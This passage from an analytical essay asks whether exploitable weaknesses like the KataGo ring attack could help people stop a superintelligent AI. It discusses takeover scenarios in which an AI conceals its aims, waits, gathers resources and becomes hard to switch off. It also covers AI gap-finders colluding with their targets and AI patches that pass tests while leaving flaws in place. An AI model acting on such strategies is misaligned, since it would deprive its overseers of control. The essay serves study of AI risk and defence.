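| 10% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 1.0% |

Adaptation has a similar effect. Suppose people can always try again after a failure, but the AI learns from each attempt, so that the success rate of new strategies halves after every 100 attempts. People's chance of ever succeeding is then about 63%, no matter how long they keep trying, because later attempts add almost nothing.

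All these figures are invented, and real attempts wouldn't be independent. People learn from failures, and they might improve as suddenly as the adversary that beat KataGo did. But institutions also copy one another. If a thousand government agencies all try variations on ten ideas, their chance of success may be closer to that of ten independent attempts than a thousand.

How many attempts people get probably depends on when the conflict becomes open. If a fairly weak AI misbehaves in small ways, developers can catch it, study it and try again, and most failures do little harm. If an AI hides its aims until it controls important computers or weapons, people may get a few attempts or none. An AI that understood this would have a reason to wait. For an open conflict with a very capable AI, I think ten attempts is a more realistic model than a thousand, but testing before release could allow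 much closer to a thousand.

### Options that a Go player doesn't have

Institutions adapt by changing laws, replacing leaders and copying methods that have worked elsewhere, although this often takes months or years. They can also bring in more resources, change the rules or refuse to play, which no player can do within the rules of Go.

*Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* argues that as strategy games become more complex, resources matter more and intelligence often matters less. Small disturbances grow, making outcomes harder to predict, and numbers and position start to decide who wins. The essay accepts that a superintelligence would easily win at StarCraft from an equal start, but claims that a minor change in the starting conditions could make winning impossible.

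The handicap match in Seoul is a partial parallel, since a two-stone lead let Shin Jinseo beat KataGo without finding a blind spot. If institutions start with most of the world's money, weapons and computers, their lead over a newly built AI could be much larger than Shin's was over KataGo.

But Shin had a lead before KataGo made its first move. People might not have a similar head start against an AI, because it could avoid open conflict until it had gathered resources, many of which people might give it voluntarily because they found it useful. Switching off an AI also gets harder once hospitals, banks and power companies depend on it.

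### Predicting defeat without predicting the moves

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would certainly wipe out humanity once AI passed some threshold, according to Quirk in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* They think people can predict that it would win without knowing how.

The book's website explains why in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* Someone playing chess against Stockfish can't predict its moves, because that would take a player at least as good as Stockfish. But they can easily predict that Stockfish will win. Similarly, as an AI gets better at steering events in the real world, it becomes easier to predict that it will achieve its goals, even though its next action becomes harder to predict.

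Ratings support this view of chess. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal uses the Elo system to estimate a 1 in 24,000 chance of beating Magnus Carlsen, which implies that titotal's rating is about 1,100. titotal adds that the real odds would depend more on whether Carlsen was drunk than on Elo. Against Stockfish 14, the same formula gives titotal a chance of about 1 in 1.3 million.

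That joke contains a serious objection to the prediction, because when a huge favourite loses, the reason may be something the ratings don't measure. Ratings would also have given Pelrine almost no chance against KataGo, but he knew of a weakness that didn't show in its ordinary results.

Yudkowsky and Soares can rightly reply that the prediction would have held before anyone had trained an adversary against KataGo, because Pelrine would almost certainly have lost. It may hold again if humanity has to fight a superintelligence without having practised on it. A more capable AI might also recognise a trap that KataGo didn't.

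The hopeful argument is a prediction of the same kind, since it gives a reason to expect a gap but doesn't locate it. People have to find the gap before it can help them win, while an AI could win by a method that nobody had foreseen. This difference matters a lot when time is short, because people may not find the gap soon enough.

The comparison with Stockfish still depends on taking over the world being like chess, where skill decides almost everything and both sides see the whole board. It also leaves open how well skill turns into success over months or years.

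### How much does long-range planning help?

Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022) that superior planning ability would give an AI only a limited advantage. They accept for the sake of argument that an AI could far outperform everyone alive today in many fields. But they think people would face it with the help of other AIs, so comparing it with unaided humans is a mistake.

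Barak and Edelman distinguish short-term from long-term goals. A short-term goal is to produce something that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. A long-term goal needs a strategy that takes years to carry out, and nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until then. They imagine two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and the other run entirely by AI. They doubt the second would have a large advantage.

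Their main reason is that the world is too unpredictable for very elaborate plans. A sophisticated weather model forecasts the next few days much better than a simple one. For a date far enough ahead, both do little better than the seasonal average, and extra skill or computing power hardly helps. If business and politics are similar, even an AI that plans as well as possible could gain little from looking far ahead.

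This supports the hopeful conclusion without needing the first premise. The AI could lose to people with more resources without making a blunder that weaker players avoid, because its better judgement gave it little advantage over such a long period.

Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish men's army entrance test scores. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above. Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scores if raw reasoning ability were the key to leading a large organisation.

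I find this evidence weak. It compares people within the fairly narrow range of human ability, and boards choose executives for many other qualities. An AI that could read every document in a company and talk to every employee at once would differ from a human executive by much more than a higher test score.

Barak and Edelman's argument about training was stronger in 2022 than it is now. If an AI learns only from the final result of a long series of actions, a mistake anywhere can make the whole attempt uninformative. With a 1% chance of reaching a dead end at each step, 37% of attempts avoid a dead end for 100 steps, but only about 0.004% do for 1,000. This is less of a problem for programs like AlphaZero, which can go back to an earlier position and try something else. When Barak and Edelman wrote, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. Developers now use it to train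 general models, some of which can work for days on one problem.

Two readers raised other objections below the essay. One pointed out that showing that most long-range plans fail isn't enough, because an AI needs to find only one that gives it a decisive advantage. This is the 1-in-200 example with the sides reversed, and it favours the AI if failed plans do it little harm or go unnoticed. The other reader doubted that science is short-term work. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone knew whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof.

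An AI might not need a long-range plan. Barak and Edelman themselves expect AI to surpass people at hacking, which gets results quickly. To prevent such attacks, they suggest using short-term AIs to help people write software with mathematical proofs of its security and to monitor other AIs. These measures would also help against human criminals, so they would be worth taking even if no AI ever tried to take over.

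### Whom would the gaps help?

A gap in an AI helps anyone trying to defeat it, not only people defending themselves from a hostile system. If a bank uses an AI to detect fraud, the people looking for its gaps include criminals.

*There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* presents the ring attack as a worrying sign for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which some researchers hope is true and which holds that AI systems will naturally learn the same basic concepts that people use. Go has very few basic concepts, and the post's author had been certain that programs would learn what liberties and living groups are. KataGo instead learned something close enough to work in training, but it failed under attack.

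The author saw two possibilities. KataGo might have nearly the right concepts, with one or two errors that more training could correct, which wouldn't be so bad. Or there might always be another exploit, however many problems its developers fixed, which would be very worrying. Nine later rounds of attack and defence each ended with a new ring attack, which points towards the second possibility.

If an AI's idea of what harms people is equally unreliable, that flaw might let people trick the AI in a conflict, but the same flaw could also be the reason for the conflict.

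### Institutions have gaps too

An AI could also search for gaps in the institutions opposing it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how AI found a flaw that human reviewers had missed in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which computers use to check that a message or website is authentic. A team that included Leiden University researchers had designed HAWK to resist attacks from future quantum computers, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

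HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years in a US government competition to choose new standards. Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, found, developed and checked an improved attack on it in about 60 hours, for around $100,000. The model worked mostly by itself. Its supervisor knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

The attack uses a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. Earlier work had proved that finding such a symmetry efficiently would help an attacker, but hadn't settled whether anyone could do it. Two copies of the model investigated the idea together. The first gave up on it too soon, but the second made it work and eventually convinced the first.

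HAWK keys now have to be twice as long to give the same security. Recovering a key for the smallest version is now expected to take 2³⁸ steps instead of 2⁶⁴, or about 67 million times fewer. Larger keys are still impractical to attack, and nobody had put HAWK into use. The competition exists to find such problems before deployment, and a candidate in an earlier contest could be broken in an hour on a laptop. So HAWK shows that an AI can quickly find something a careful review process has overlooked, but it isn't an example of an institution collapsing.

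The conditions were much like those for the attack on KataGo. The design was public and didn't change during the attack, and the model could test ideas privately without limit. Many institutions are similarly open. They publish their laws, technical standards and sometimes their software, and change them slowly. People benefit from this openness, but it also lets an AI practise attacks on a copy.

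People can take longer to check an AI's results than the AI took to find them. In the same project, the model spent a week improving an attack on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Two Anthropic researchers, who were not experts in cryptography, then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because they could run it from beginning to end.

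At first, the model wouldn't work seriously on AES because it claimed that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. A researcher had to keep telling it to look for something new. An AI could likewise miss gaps in human institutions by assuming that experts must already have found them all, as people assumed with KataGo.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Software shows what happens when the search for gaps becomes cheap. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers and companies access to its models to find and fix flaws in important software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares two updates of the project's public figures:

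| | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 | +11,813 |
| Listed publicly | 2,736 | 7,349 | +4,613 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 | +15 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 | +174 |

According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), the public list contains 5,276 flaws, excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports. The people who maintain the software have received reports of 4,866 that nobody has marked as fixed. If they really fixed only 15 every eight weeks, clearing that backlog would take about 50 years.

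The situation is probably not that bad. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's analysis against Anthropic's figures and thinks only some of its criticism holds up. The public list covers flaws that Anthropic reports to open-source projects. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco also find flaws in their own products and repair them quietly, and those repairs don't appear on the list. VulnCheck has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the list marks as fixed.

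Limited human attention seems to be a large part of the problem. Anthropic said in October that it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It began sending unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports. By early November he had assessed 34 of them, according to Poireault, and found that 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor. False alarms take up time that maintainers need for fixing real flaws.

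Attackers don't appear to have gained much from these flaws so far. VulnCheck knows of only two of the 442 that have been exploited. But an institution facing a hostile AI would be in a worse position than these maintainers, because the AI wouldn't report what it found. The AI would need only a few usable flaws, while the defenders would have to fix nearly all of them or limit the damage any one could do.

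AI can also speed up repairs. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many fixes as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster. Both are large companies that control their own software. A volunteer with a backlog of bug reports may not be able to keep up, even with the same tools.

Repairs written by AI don't always work either. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two models released earlier in 2026 to fix six serious flaws. The models seldom removed every known way of exploiting a flaw without changing how the program behaved. They often blocked only some of the exploits, or added checks that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The study covers only six difficult cases, and newer models may do better.

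### Could people use other AIs to find the gaps?

People could use another AI to look for gaps in the one they want to stop. In the ring attack, one AI found a weakness in another that was far stronger overall. So the searching AI might not need to be as capable as its target, or take as much computing power to train.

Developers have better access to their own models than Wang's team had to KataGo. They can see the weights, reset a model to the same state, and run the same situation thousands of times. If a model escaped or turned against them, they would normally still have a copy. They might also learn about its weaknesses from related models, since the ring attack worked against several Go programs built by different teams.

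Human institutions lack a good simulation in which to search for such gaps. Go has fixed rules, runs quickly on a computer and always produces a winner, but nobody can simulate a struggle between an AI and a country nearly as well. A search that relied on a poor simulation might find a trick that works only in that simulation. A model that realised it was being tested might also behave differently than it would in a real conflict.

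The AI that searches for gaps also has to be trustworthy. If it came from the same developer and similar training as its target, it might miss the same things, or it might share the target's aims and keep quiet about what it found. Barak and Edelman would use systems restricted to short tasks whose results people can check. Searching for gaps fits that restriction fairly well, because people can test a proposed attack on a copy of the target, much as Anthropic's researchers could run the attack on HAWK.

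An AI could use the same methods to find and repair its own gaps. In Go, repeated repairs didn't make KataGo safe from attack. If that pattern held for a general-purpose AI, it would help people in a conflict with the AI, provided they could keep searching for gaps. But the same pattern would also help an AI searching for gaps in human institutions, and the AI could probably search faster.

A developer that found a gap in advance could train it away or keep it secret for use as a last resort. Training it away would make the AI safer to rely on in ordinary use but remove a possible means of stopping it. Secrecy is risky because criminals, a rival government or the AI itself might find the same gap. Fixing most gaps seems better, especially if people can keep a more dependable way of stopping the AI, such as control over the computers it runs on.
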